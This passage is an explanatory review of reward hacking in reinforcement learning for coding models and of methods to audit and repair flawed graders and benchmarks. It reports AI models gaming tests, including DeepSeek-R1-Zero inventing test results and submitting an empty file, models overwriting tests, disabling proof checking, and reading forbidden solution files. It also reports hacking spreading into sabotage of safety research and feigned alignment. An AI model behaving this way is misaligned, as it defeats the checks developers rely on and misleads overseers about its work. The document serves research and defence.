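The models weren't learning to exploit the weak tests. Throughout training, about 15 percent of the attempts that passed the original tests failed the larger set. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these and found that 47.6 percent were really wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the larger set or its inputs. If the model had been learning an exploit, the share of false accepts should have risen, but it stayed flat. It also didn't rise in 800-step runs with two other models, although the check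 on one of them could easily have missed a small increase.

The wrong programs had little in common that training could reinforce. In the largest group of related errors, all 55 programs were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake.

Zhang's result is good evidence about small models and short exercises, but it doesn't settle what weak tests do in a lab's training. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote each answer in one go. The Qwen models in the main comparison also improved by only 1.6 to 2.9 points on new problems, so even a loss of 0.75 points would have been a large part of the gain. A stronger model with a whole repository to explore has more ways to find an exploit and more to gain from it.

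Some evidence suggests that better tests help in that setting. According to Rajan, Arctic-SWE, a 2026 project on training agents for long coding tasks, strengthened the tests in three public training collections, including R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench V2, and reported gains from training. The project also covers the design of the training system, so stronger tests may not account for all of its results.

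The non-profit research group EleutherAI had trouble getting models to reward hack even when it tried. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Some exploits were as easy as inserting a particular comment, while others were hard for the best open models of the time. Each problem contained a hint from which a model could, at least in principle, work out the exploit.

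The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the prompts, the mix of exploits and the training settings. Unless they told the models to look for exploits, hacking rose very slowly or not at all. In one typical run, the reward grew about five times as fast as the measure of hacking. That measure also overstated hacking, because many of the programs it counted as hacks were genuine but faulty attempts that had passed weak tests.

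EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5 percent, even though it was about as good at finding them.

The choice of model can't fully explain why EleutherAI saw so little hacking, since Qwen 3 models learned to hack in both *SimHack* and *Countdown-Code*. The environments probably matter too. A model that learns to overwrite a test in *Countdown-Code* can earn the reward the same way on every later task, while EleutherAI's models needed different exploits for different graders.

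### Hacking outside the training environment

Cheating learned on one set of tasks can carry over to others. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of their trained models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, and showed the models some of the tests. They then measured what share of the solutions that passed these visible tests were cheats, such as programs with the expected answers written in. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 3 percent before their training to 38 percent afterwards, and for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it rose from 4 to 41 percent. A language model labelled the cheats, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to good.

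The models had become more willing to cheat in whatever way the new task allowed, rather than simply repeating the file edits they had used in training. But both settings involved coding work scored by tests, so the results don't show that the habit would spread to office work.

A comparison between two DeepSeek models suggests that something similar may happen in large-scale training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested models on multi-step tasks, such as searching logs or building a data pipeline, that contained shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut 0.6 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9 percent. Both models had the same pretraining, but DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on example answers.

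On one task, R1-Zero was supposed to submit a machine learning model. It read the grader's code and found that the grader never opened the model. It then made up plausible test results and submitted an empty file. In its reasoning, R1-Zero described this as a way to produce a valid submission in the time available.

The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference, because the two models' training also differed in other ways after pretraining. V3 may have learned to follow instructions more faithfully from training on example answers, a stage R1-Zero didn't have. The sample is also small. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains containing 140 more, so the two rates would correspond to 1 and 25 exploits in 180 tasks.

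### Does hacking lead to other kinds of misbehaviour?

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) examines whether the effects go beyond cheating. "Emergent misalignment" means that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) summarises an Anthropic experiment. Anthropic's researchers gave a model knowledge of certain exploits, either through specially written training documents or through its prompt. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own production training, where the exploits worked. When they tested the model in other situations after it had learned to hack, it sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users,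 reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims.

The study is important because it used a leading lab's real environments. But the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits, so the results are better evidence of what can follow once a model hacks than of how often a model would start hacking unaided. When the researchers told the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, it still hacked, but the other misbehaviour mostly didn't appear. This suggests that whether hacking leads to other misbehaviour depends partly on whether the model associates hacking with breaking rules.

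Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models and a set of programming contest problems. Most of the models learned to hack under most conditions, but other misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the runs they list where the prompt described the exploits, the average rate of misbehaviour across tests ranged from 4.0 to 6.4 percent. The range was 5.7 to 12.8 percent when the models learned about the exploits from training documents.

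Most of the increase came from one scenario, in which the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by inventing a compliance violation and blaming a colleague. One trained model did this 65 percent of the time. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, changed very little when the prompt described the exploits, and it didn't learn to hack from the documents alone.

Hacking may not explain all of the misbehaviour. In two of the four models, the documents about exploits raised the misbehaviour score before any reinforcement learning. One model also became slightly more misaligned after the same reinforcement learning with the exploits disabled.

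Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer link in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and told it about two ways to get past them. Misbehaviour in other situations rose as the model started to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Closing the loopholes also reduced misbehaviour, which is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled that change.

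Jose and Stastny confirmed that telling a model in its prompt that hacking is acceptable prevents most of the spread from hacking to other misbehaviour, although Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit in their models. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach a model this idea before it learned to hack, using about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking when asked. But after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that hadn't read the documents.

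These three studies show that hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, but the effect depends heavily on the model and on how the training presents the exploit. The exploits were all obvious cheats, such as ending a program before its tests run. A program that passes because a test is missing looks like an honest attempt, and there is no comparable evidence that rewarding such programs makes a model worse in other ways.

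### Which flaws do the most harm

When a lab decides what to fix, the number of tasks a single exploit works on probably matters more than the number of tasks with a flaw. If a model can replace the program that runs the tests, or find the answer in each repository's version history, the same action earns a reward thousands of times. A bias in an LLM judge, such as giving higher scores to certain phrases, can have the same effect. These flaws are the most likely to teach the model a lasting habit, especially if many of the tasks are too hard for it to solve honestly.

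A task whose tests reject every correct solution mostly wastes computing time, provided it has no exploit. Random crashes also waste computing time because they slow learning. But crashes that depend on the model's actions, like the memory failures described earlier, can teach the model to be less careful, even without an exploit.

On short exercises, weak tests that each accept a few unrelated mistakes seem to do the least harm to the model. The main problem there is a misleading training score. These tests could do more harm with a stronger model, which might learn a single exploit that works on many of them because they share a weakness, such as checking only the inputs shown in the instruction.

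## How are flaws found before training?

Before training on a task, a developer can run it, read its files, let models attempt it or attack its grader. The checks that take the least effort mostly find tasks that don't work or whose graders reject correct solutions. Finding a grader that accepts wrong work is harder, because somebody has to produce plausible wrong work and show that it is wrong. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from benchmarks, where outsiders can compare an audit's findings with the maintainers' repairs.

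### Running the reference solution and an empty attempt

The most basic check runs the grader twice and needs no language model. The builder applies the reference solution in a fresh container and confirms that it passes, then starts another container, changes nothing and confirms that the grader gives no reward. If the reference solution fails, the cause may be a missing package, a tight time limit or a test that rejects the builder's own answer. Repeating the check months later also catches tasks that broke when a website or software package changed. Buchanan and colleagues report that every such change they found in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had broken the reference solution.

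Submitting an empty attempt catches graders that reward inaction. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a case in τ-bench, where a model plays a customer service agent. In 38 percent of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader checks only that the booking database stays the same, so an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks. It scored 38 percent overall, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o. A better grader would also check what the agent told the customer.

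Other trivial attempts are worth running, such as printing the entire database. An agent can pass a few τ-bench tasks this way because their graders check for a piece of text anywhere in the reply.

Zhu and colleagues collected problems like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Reviewers use it to check, for example, whether the environment resets fully between tasks, whether the model can reach the answers, and whether a program can solve each task automatically. They still have to recognise the faults themselves. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found faulty tasks in seven and faulty scoring in seven. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite the tests without the password.

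Passing both runs doesn't make a task sound. Every SETA task had passed them, yet some still had exploitable graders or unstated requirements.

### Reading the files

A language model can compare a task's files without running anything, for a few cents more per task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* describes BenchGuard, a tool that puts the instruction, reference solution, grader and environment settings into a single prompt. The model works out what the task requires, checks each file against the others and merges findings that have the same cause.

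This works well for finding plain contradictions. In one ScienceAgentBench task, the model had to analyse a file called "ecg_1000hz.csv", but the reference solution read a different file. In another, the model had to list drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader searched the list for the name "Foscarnet". Both tasks had been through several rounds of human review.

A test on 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench was fairer, because experts had already revised 17 of them without seeing BenchGuard's output. Those revisions dealt with 24 separate problems. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly, and five models together identified 20. The whole audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

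The five models also produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor warnings. Reviewing those that didn't match the experts' revisions took less than an hour and left five groups of probable faults. In one case, the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not.

*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) tries to prove that two files conflict, instead of relying on a model's opinion. One agent reads the bug report and the code, but not the tests, and writes a precise specification in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects them to the specification. If the specified behaviour fails a test, Lean can certify that no program could satisfy both the specification and the test.

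The certificate covers the translations, which may not match the original task. Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 certified conflicts by hand and judged the translations faithful in 52 of them. Of the wrong verdicts they examined, 69 percent came from the step that connects the specification to the tests, and none came from Lean's proof checking.

They tested the method on 349 SWE-bench tasks, first with the original tests and then with tests they had altered to contradict the instruction. The table compares it with an LLM judge that could read and run the code and tests. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol.

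| | LLM judge, majority of five votes | SpecGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory tasks reported | 60.2% | 57.0% |
| Contradictory tasks passed as consistent | 39.8% | 8.1% |
| Contradictory tasks left without a verdict | 0% | 34.9% |
| Original tasks wrongly reported | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| Cost per task | $0.84 | $0.26 |

SpecGuard reported slightly fewer conflicts than the judge, but it missed far fewer, as Biyani and Dvijotham emphasise, because it often returned no verdict where the judge wrongly cleared the task. A developer who set aside every task without a verdict would catch about 92 percent of the contradictory tasks, but would also hold back about 24 percent of the originals. Running SpecGuard with Claude Fable 5 raised its detection rate to 72.8 percent.

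SpecGuard looks only for tasks that no program can satisfy, so it can't detect tests that check too little, because a correct program still passes them. BenchGuard also looks for missing tests, but what a long test file leaves out is harder to notice than a mismatch between two filenames.

### Letting strong models attempt the task

Some faults appear only when a model attempts the task. Wang and colleagues surveyed 168 benchmarks by having an auditor read their files, and for eight of them they also gave the auditor records of real attempts. With the records, the share of tasks in which the auditor found a major problem rose by about 8.5 percentage points on average. Reading the files alone had flagged only about half of the major problems found with the records. The records revealed environments that had changed or become contaminated, while the files were better for finding leaked tests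 and ambiguous descriptions.

The auditor has to decide whether each failure is the model's fault or the task's. If several models follow the instruction in different ways and fail the same assertion, that suggests the task is at fault. Records of the models' attempts seem to make these judgements more reliable. In a sample of 25 major problems that the auditor reported from such records on SWE-bench Verified, people fully confirmed 92 percent. The figure was 73 percent for problems reported from files alone, but that sample came from 12 benchmarks, so the comparison is rough.

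Sometimes agents fail because of the time limit. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. Allowing up to 32 times as long removed most of the timeouts and closed most of a 20-point gap between two programs for running GPT-5.4 as an agent. An auditor who sees only runs under the default limit could mistake a slow agent for an incapable one, or a tight limit for a hard task.

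Zhu and colleagues recommend checking easy tasks that models fail, which may be impossible, and hard tasks that models pass while failing easier ones, which may contain shortcuts. They found one such shortcut in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites. Agents kept passing one kind of task that required them to make a web application contact a forbidden server. They could contact the server directly from the same network, and the grader counted this as a success. Blocking that route lowered the success rate by 10 percent.

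Running attempts at a task costs more than reading it. The 2,225 attempts behind *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* cost about $2,500, or slightly over $1 each, and an auditor needs several per task. A lab will pay for attempts during training anyway, so running some of them early adds less than their full price to its bill.

The main weakness of this method is that it depends on what the models happen to try. If they all solve the task honestly, their attempts show that a correct solution can pass, but not whether a wrong one would.

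### Attacking the grader

An auditor can search for false accepts by telling a model to earn the reward without doing the task. This attacker can be "blind", seeing only what a model in training would see, or "white-box", seeing the tests as well. Access to the tests makes weaknesses easier to find but may reveal exploits that a model in training would be unlikely to discover.

Rajan used both kinds of attack on four benchmarks released in 2026, making one attempt of each kind on most tasks. In Terminal-Bench 4.1 and Terminal-Bench-Science, the few successful attacks all came from an attacker that had read the grader. One task required a mathematical proof in Lean, and the attacker got a false proof accepted by switching off the part of Lean that checks proofs. In another, the grader generated a hidden text from a fixed starting number, so the attacker could generate the same text instead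 of decoding it.

An attacker that can't see the grader can make up for some of that disadvantage by working longer. In Rajan's hour-long attacks on the science tasks, the agent had to work out what the grader probably checked, build its own imitation of it and try at least three kinds of attack. It wasn't allowed to read the tests or tamper with the grading. It failed on all 61 tasks, which is encouraging, but a model in training would have many more chances and could try tampering.

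The cost of finding flaws depends on the method. Short attacks, in which a model proposes a few patches without exploring the repository, are cheap. Rajan spent about $10 on model calls for three rounds of them against 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. An hour-long session with a strong agent costs far more.

Attacking a grader reveals almost nothing about false rejects, and the successful attacks need checking because an attacker that can't see the reference solution often submits the correct fix. In Rajan's three rounds without the reference solution, 31 percent of the passing "exploits" were correct fixes, compared with 4 percent when the attacker could see part of the fix and was told to avoid it. In one case, the attacker labelled its patch a "minimal true fix".

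### Comparing a passing attempt with the reference

To separate exploits from real solutions, an auditor can run the suspicious patch and the reference on the same inputs. Rajan first compares the changed lines as text, ignoring spacing and comments, which identifies simple copies of the reference without running either patch. Rajan then uses the comparison program described earlier, in which a language model also marks the inputs that the instruction mentions.

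The program runs twice on the reference solution and once on the patch. If the reference gives two different results for an input, perhaps because the code uses random numbers, Rajan ignores that input. Any difference on the remaining inputs shows that the patch behaves differently from the reference. Rajan had read 20 of the patches beforehand and labelled those equivalent to the reference, and the program's results matched every label.

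This method also works on training data that a lab already has, since it needs only attempts that passed. Comparing 873 patches from SWE-smith's training data cost about $46 in fees, or 5 cents each, and the later audit of about 400 attempts from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces cost $2.51.

Interpreting the differences is harder because many are harmless. If the reference is wrong, a patch that repeats its mistake looks correct. A patch can also match the reference on all the chosen inputs but fail on others.

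Rajan confirmed exploits in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-Bench Pro V2. Another 35 had a passing patch that the comparison couldn't classify, and Rajan left them out of the count. The number of hackable tasks in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 23 to 58, or higher if the attacker missed exploits in other tasks.

Terminal tasks may not have a single function to call, so Rajan instead replayed every action in a recorded attempt to rebuild the container's final state, then compared that state with the reference solution's. Of 142 passing attempts at Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, 4 were wrong.

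### Corrupting a correct answer

Grader mutation damages a correct answer in known ways and runs the damaged versions through the real grader, which should reject every one that is clearly wrong. Rajan tested 40 graders from Terminal-Bench-Science, which check outputs such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps, on 780 damaged outputs, about 20 per task. A program made these with changes such as rescaling values, cutting off the end or replacing numbers with blanks.

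Rajan's attacks had missed the weaknesses in all five graders that failed this test. The short attacks failed on all five tasks, and the hour-long attacks failed on the four they finished. Attackers look for ways to avoid the work. Mutation introduces small or large errors into completed work, so it finds loose tolerances and unchecked columns, which are more likely to reward an honest mistake than a deliberate shortcut.

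Making the damaged outputs doesn't require a language model, but deciding which ones should fail can require an expert. One grader accepted a map of a physical property called susceptibility after Rajan multiplied all its values by 1.34. Standard methods for making such maps tend to underestimate the values, so an expert has to decide how much error is reasonable. Rajan fixed the other four graders and left this one unchanged.

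For coding tasks, the equivalent is to remove part of the reference solution, as in the *Veritas* audit of DeepSWE.

An LLM judge needs a slightly different test, because it may respond to the style of an answer more than the substance. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, rewrite an answer in two ways. One version changes the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, and keeps the meaning. The other keeps the format and changes the content. They then calculate:

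G = format effect ÷ (format effect + content effect)

Each effect is the average drop in the judge's score after that kind of change. The full formula also adds a tiny number to the denominator to keep it from being zero. If reformatting lowers the score by 0.3 and changing the content lowers it by 0.1, G is 0.75, which suggests that the answer earned its score mostly through its format. In one example, a repetitive answer full of headings and bullet points got 8.2 out of 10 from the judge and 5.1 from people.

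Akter and colleagues built this test to monitor models during training. The full system, which includes two other detectors, found 78.6 percent of the answers that people had labelled as gaming the judge, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. A developer could run the same rewrites on a judge before training, but these results don't show how many of the judge's biases that would reveal.

### How maintainers audited Terminal-Bench 2.0

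Auditors combine these methods. The best-documented example is the audit that produced Terminal-Bench 2.1. Version 2.0 had gone through human review, automated review and attacks before its release, yet within months it had more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues built a workflow with three agents to investigate the reports.

An evidence agent first gathers the task's files, records of earlier attempts and any public complaints. It organises this material without judging it. An auditor agent then reads the evidence and gives the task one main label:

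- no defect
- a mismatch between the instruction and the tests
- drift, meaning that something outside the task has changed since its release
- an environment problem, such as too little memory

The auditor also locates the fault and proposes a repair. A verifier agent then runs the reference solution, challenges the label, looks for missing evidence and checks whether the repair addresses the cause. Buchanan and colleagues added this step because, in a pilot, the auditor had been unreliable at spotting drift. Each run allows at most five rounds of repair. The agents can't change the benchmark themselves, and a human maintainer reviews every proposal.

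The maintainers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Of those 28, 11 had already appeared in an audit by Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, and five came from other public reports. The workflow found 14 that weren't on those lists. (These add up to 30 because of overlaps.) Sixteen of the 28 tasks had a mismatch between instruction and tests, 12 had drifted and 8 had environment problems, with some tasks in more than one group.

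Attempts made after the repairs suggest that many of these faults were real and serious. The average pass rate rose from 15 percent or less to more than 50 percent on five tasks. On one of them, which asks for a single file that works as both a C and a Python program, it rose from 5 to 80 percent. The tests had often been rejecting valid solutions.

To see whether the results depended on the model, Buchanan and colleagues ran the audit with two coding agents, one using Claude Opus 4.6 and the other GPT-5.4. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The two agents reached 0.80 on the main label. Cheaper models reached 0.55 to 0.77 on the simpler question of whether to flag a task, but only 0.21 to 0.41 on drift, so for drift the maintainers rely on running the reference solution. Two models can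 also agree because they make the same mistakes, so agreement doesn't measure accuracy.

The maintainers repaired 57.1 percent of the tasks that the workflow flagged (its precision) by the final release, and the workflow had flagged 71.4 percent of the tasks they repaired (its recall). They repaired 28 tasks in total, so these percentages correspond to 35 flagged tasks, 20 of which were repaired. The auditors couldn't search the web during this test, so they couldn't look up the public reports.

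Buchanan and colleagues warn that these figures don't measure independent discovery. The workflow had helped decide which tasks needed repair, so the test partly compares it with its own earlier output. They recommend using the workflow for triage, with people making the final decisions.

Wang and colleagues checked the same repairs more independently, by running their own auditor on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and comparing its findings with an earlier draft of the maintainers' changes. Excluding four simple fixes, the draft addressed 21 problems in 18 tasks. The auditor identified 14 of these exactly, a recall of 66.7 percent, and 58.3 percent of its findings matched a repair. Most of the other findings that people checked by hand were also real faults. However, the two audits weren't fully independent, since both used Claude Opus 4.6.

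The workflow did well on a second set of tasks that it hadn't been used to repair. Buchanan and colleagues ran it on 34 randomly chosen tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. It flagged 14, and the collection's developers confirmed 12 of them. The developers also reviewed the 20 tasks it hadn't flagged, a step most evaluations of this kind skip. They reported three kinds of fault it had missed: a wrong reference answer, a grader whose results varied between runs and a question with two plausible answers. It had also missed two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks.

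Loose graders may be a larger gap. The four wrong attempts that Rajan found by replaying Terminal-Bench 2 records would still pass in version 2.1. One, for the adaptive-rejection-sampler task, was a program for drawing random samples that gave wrong results for lopsided distributions, but the tests tried only the symmetrical bell curve. The maintainers had revised the task's instruction and reference solution but not its tests. The auditor's instructions include checking that the grader rejects invalid solutions, but the label for mismatches mainly describes vague instructions and overly strict tests. Most of the evidence also came from failures and complaints, and few people complain when a wrong answer passes.

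### Testing detectors with planted flaws

An audit's accuracy is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the real flaws. The people best placed to write one are often the people who wrote the task, and they already missed those flaws. One solution is to plant flaws and check whether the audit finds them.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant exploits in the environment and detect when a model uses them. They place a layer of software between the model and the environment that every action passes through. For each planted exploit, a simple rule returns 1 if an action uses it and 0 if it doesn't, so nobody has to read the attempt or guess what the model intended.

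Their first version used text games such as Wordle. In some games, they planted a hidden file containing the answer, and in others, a bug in the source code. In two-player games, they planted a file that revealed the opponent's instructions or let the model change what the opponent saw.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the idea to all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. A script adds a folder called "admin" that contains the reference solution and the tests, and the operating system logs every time the model opens one of those files. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5 percent of tasks. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9 percent, and an instruction not to access solutions or tests reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 16.3 percent of tasks even after an explicit instruction not to read the folder.

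Developers can test detectors against the log. They can hide it from an LLM judge, ask the judge to read the recorded attempts and identify those that used the planted files, and then count its misses and false alarms. With ordinary attempts, they would have to compare the judge with human reviewers, who also make mistakes.

But the answer key records only the planted exploits, so a model that cheats in another way counts as honest. If a detector correctly noticed the other exploit, that would count as a false alarm.

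Opening a file isn't always cheating. The note in the admin folder explains what the files are for but contains no instruction to keep out. In one attempt without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. This attempt is logged as a hack, though a developer might not consider it one.

A detector that catches one planted exploit may miss others. In the text games, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer file, but it exploited the planted bug in 28 percent of its runs. A test that planted only the answer file would have given a detector nothing to find in this model's runs. Developers therefore need to plant several kinds of exploit, including some that resemble the subtle weaknesses of real graders.

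The same approach can test tools that look for faulty tasks. Biyani and Dvijotham altered tests to contradict the task instructions, and also collected 22 real contradictions that Python developers had reported on GitHub in 2026. SpecGuard detected 57 percent of the planted contradictions and 9 of the real ones, or 41 percent. It wrongly cleared one real contradiction and gave no verdict on the other 12. With only 22 real cases, the difference could be due to chance. But planted contradictions may well be easier to find, because whoever plants one makes sure that the test clearly conflicts with the instructions, while many real bug reports never specify the disputed behaviour.

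## How is a flawed grader repaired without breaking the task?

One example, such as a wrong patch that passes, is enough to show that a grader is flawed. A repaired grader has to reject that patch and still accept every valid solution, but nobody has a complete list of valid solutions. In practice, repairers test the new grader on the few correct solutions they have, often only the reference solution. In several experiments, repaired graders that passed this check still rejected other correct solutions. Better methods test each repair on a wider range of honest attempts and then try again to exploit the repaired grader.

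### Tests that block a known exploit

Rajan tried the most direct kind of repair on eight hackable tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4, which had found the exploits, wrote new tests that the exploits should fail. Rajan ran each test on the reference solution, discarded any test the solution failed, and had Sonnet 4 try again. An LLM judge then read the remaining tests and decided whether each would block its exploit.

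Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) failed on the reference solution, so a grader that used them would reject correct work. Rajan looked closely at six failing tests and found a definite bug in each. One passed the same argument to a function twice, which Python doesn't allow. Another expected Django's "escape" function, which encodes HTML symbols, to decode them.

Rajan also checked the judge by running the tests it had assessed on both the reference solution and the exploit. Across four versions of the experiment, the judge marked a test as blocking its exploit 92 times. Rajan could settle 61 of these cases, and the judge was right in 31. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference solution too, and in 16 it passed on both, so it blocked nothing. All 14 came from the one version that skipped the reference check. In the other three versions, the judge was right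 in 26 of 42 cases, which is still poor given that a program can check each verdict by running two commands.

The errors matter more when a task has several exploits, because a repair has to stop all of them. In the version without the reference check, the judge marked seven of the eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The first version of Rajan's paper relied on the judge and reported nine repairs in 11 tasks.

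Running everything also exposed two bugs in Rajan's own software that had produced no error messages. In the three versions with the reference check, the tests targeted the wrong exploits because a later experiment had overwritten a file. A script had also dropped any part of a patch that didn't fit the code. Those three versions repaired two tasks at most, but because of the bugs, this result is weak evidence about the value of the reference check.

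The experiment was small and Sonnet 4 is an old model. Rajan has since run the process on a much larger scale, counting a repair only if the reference solution passes the new test and the wrong patch fails it. Of the 324 wrong fixes found in SWE-smith's training data, 290 now have such a test, as do all nine found in Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. For the other 34 in SWE-smith, no test met both conditions. Each test had to reject only one wrong patch, so the success rate isn't comparable with the earlier count of repaired tasks.

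It also doesn't measure how many valid solutions the new tests would reject. Rajan wrote tests for 12 wrong patches on eight tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, then ran them on all 437 patches from the public leaderboard that had passed those tasks. The new tests rejected 31 patches, including the original 12. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, which could be wrong fixes that earlier checks missed or good solutions that differ from the reference.

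### When the reference is the only check

KernelBench is a benchmark in which models write faster versions of GPU programs. Zhong and colleagues used AI agents to attack and patch its grader. To save computing time, they accepted any patch that still let the reference solution pass. Before the repairs, 76 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks and 98 percent of its honest attempts passed on their evaluation task. After eight rounds, the grader rejected every attack and every honest attempt.

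The patches had disabled "load_inline", a standard way to add custom GPU code in the PyTorch library. The task's instructions show models how to use it, but the reference solution doesn't use it, so the check still passed. Zhong and colleagues then showed the repairing agent the honest attempts that had failed. The agent relaxed two of the defences, and the honest pass rate returned to 98 percent while the attacks still failed. The grader could therefore be secure without rejecting good work, once the agent had seen enough examples of it.

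On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues instead had a model attempt the task after each patch, and kept the patch only if the attempt passed. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks fell from 39 to 17 percent, but its pass rate on honest attempts also fell, from 76.1 to 65.2 percent. One new check, for a task about debugging a statistical model, compared the program's internal calculations with a reference. It stopped programs that faked their results, but also rejected legitimate programs that used regularisation, a common technique that changes those calculations. A single passing attempt shows only that some solution still passes. Part of the fall in the honest pass rate may be an improvement, because the old grader may have accepted some wrong solutions.

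Another approach is to generate the missing variety of solutions. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified by having a language model write altered versions of each reference solution. Three models voted on whether each version still behaved like the reference. The tool then loosened tests that rejected equivalent versions and added tests to catch wrong versions that had passed.

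Yu and colleagues then read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had at least one test that depended on peculiarities of the reference solution. The reference passed all of these tests, so running it could not reveal the problem. Yu and colleagues call this a false-negative rate of 10.6 percent. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this figure is the share of tasks with a bad new test, not the share of valid patches that the tests would reject, which is unknown. After Yu and colleagues corrected or removed the bad tests, the new suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 leaderboard patches that had passed before.

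Tests can be evaluated more directly by running them on many patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 benchmark tasks, then ran the tests on an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model overall, met the usual standard for a good test on 59.3 percent of tasks: its tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference solution. Its tests also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one on only 9.2 percent of tasks. On average, they rejected 88.6 percent of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2 percent of the correct ones.

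One of these tasks concerns Caddy, a web server that crashed when a user listed several default network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test met the usual standard, but it was too loose because it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. It was also too strict because it required an error message for an empty list, which the bug report never mentions.

Repairing a grader is probably easier than these figures suggest. A repairer normally has the reference solution and the existing tests to work from, and the researchers had removed the tasks that were easy for most agents. They also used the official tests to determine which patches were correct, so errors in those tests may account for some of the disagreements.

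### Grading in a clean container

Adding tests won't stop a model that can replace the program running them. Developers can write a rule against each such trick, but another often remains. Wang and colleagues had an agent patch the ten benchmarks that BenchJack had broken. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but a new attack showed that the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the benchmarks. The patches were easiest to get around where the model's program and the grader ran in the same process.

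The remedy is to grade the work in a container the model never had access to. When the model finishes, the system copies the files the model was asked to produce into a new container, which has its own clean copy of the grader and the software the grader needs, so a forged test program stays behind in the old container. At least one developer does this in training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers evaluated each submitted patch in a separate environment so that the model couldn't carry changes from its own environment into the grader.

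If the list of files to copy is too broad, tampered files get through, and if it's too narrow, it leaves out files that a valid solution needs. Zeng and colleagues generate a first list automatically by running the reference solution in a throwaway container and recording which files it changes. This list is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working folder.

When Claude Opus 5 had a list of published exploits to follow, this separation alone reduced its attack success rate on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks from 95.4 to 18.3 percent. All eight exploits on the list involve replacing or hijacking programs that the grader uses. But when Opus 5 could read the grader's code, it still succeeded in 96.1 percent of attempts, because a clean container doesn't fix a test that checks too little.

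### The hacker-fixer loop

To deal with the remaining weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues developed the method that Zhong and colleagues had used on KernelBench into what they call a hacker-fixer loop. For Terminal-Bench it ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than the three they later used to attack the results. Each round has five steps:

1. A "hacker" agent reads the grader's code and tries, up to three times, to earn the reward without doing the task. A judge model checks whether a success was really a hack.
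2. A "fixer" agent studies the successful attack and changes the grader, the model's container or the list of files to copy. It can't change the instruction.
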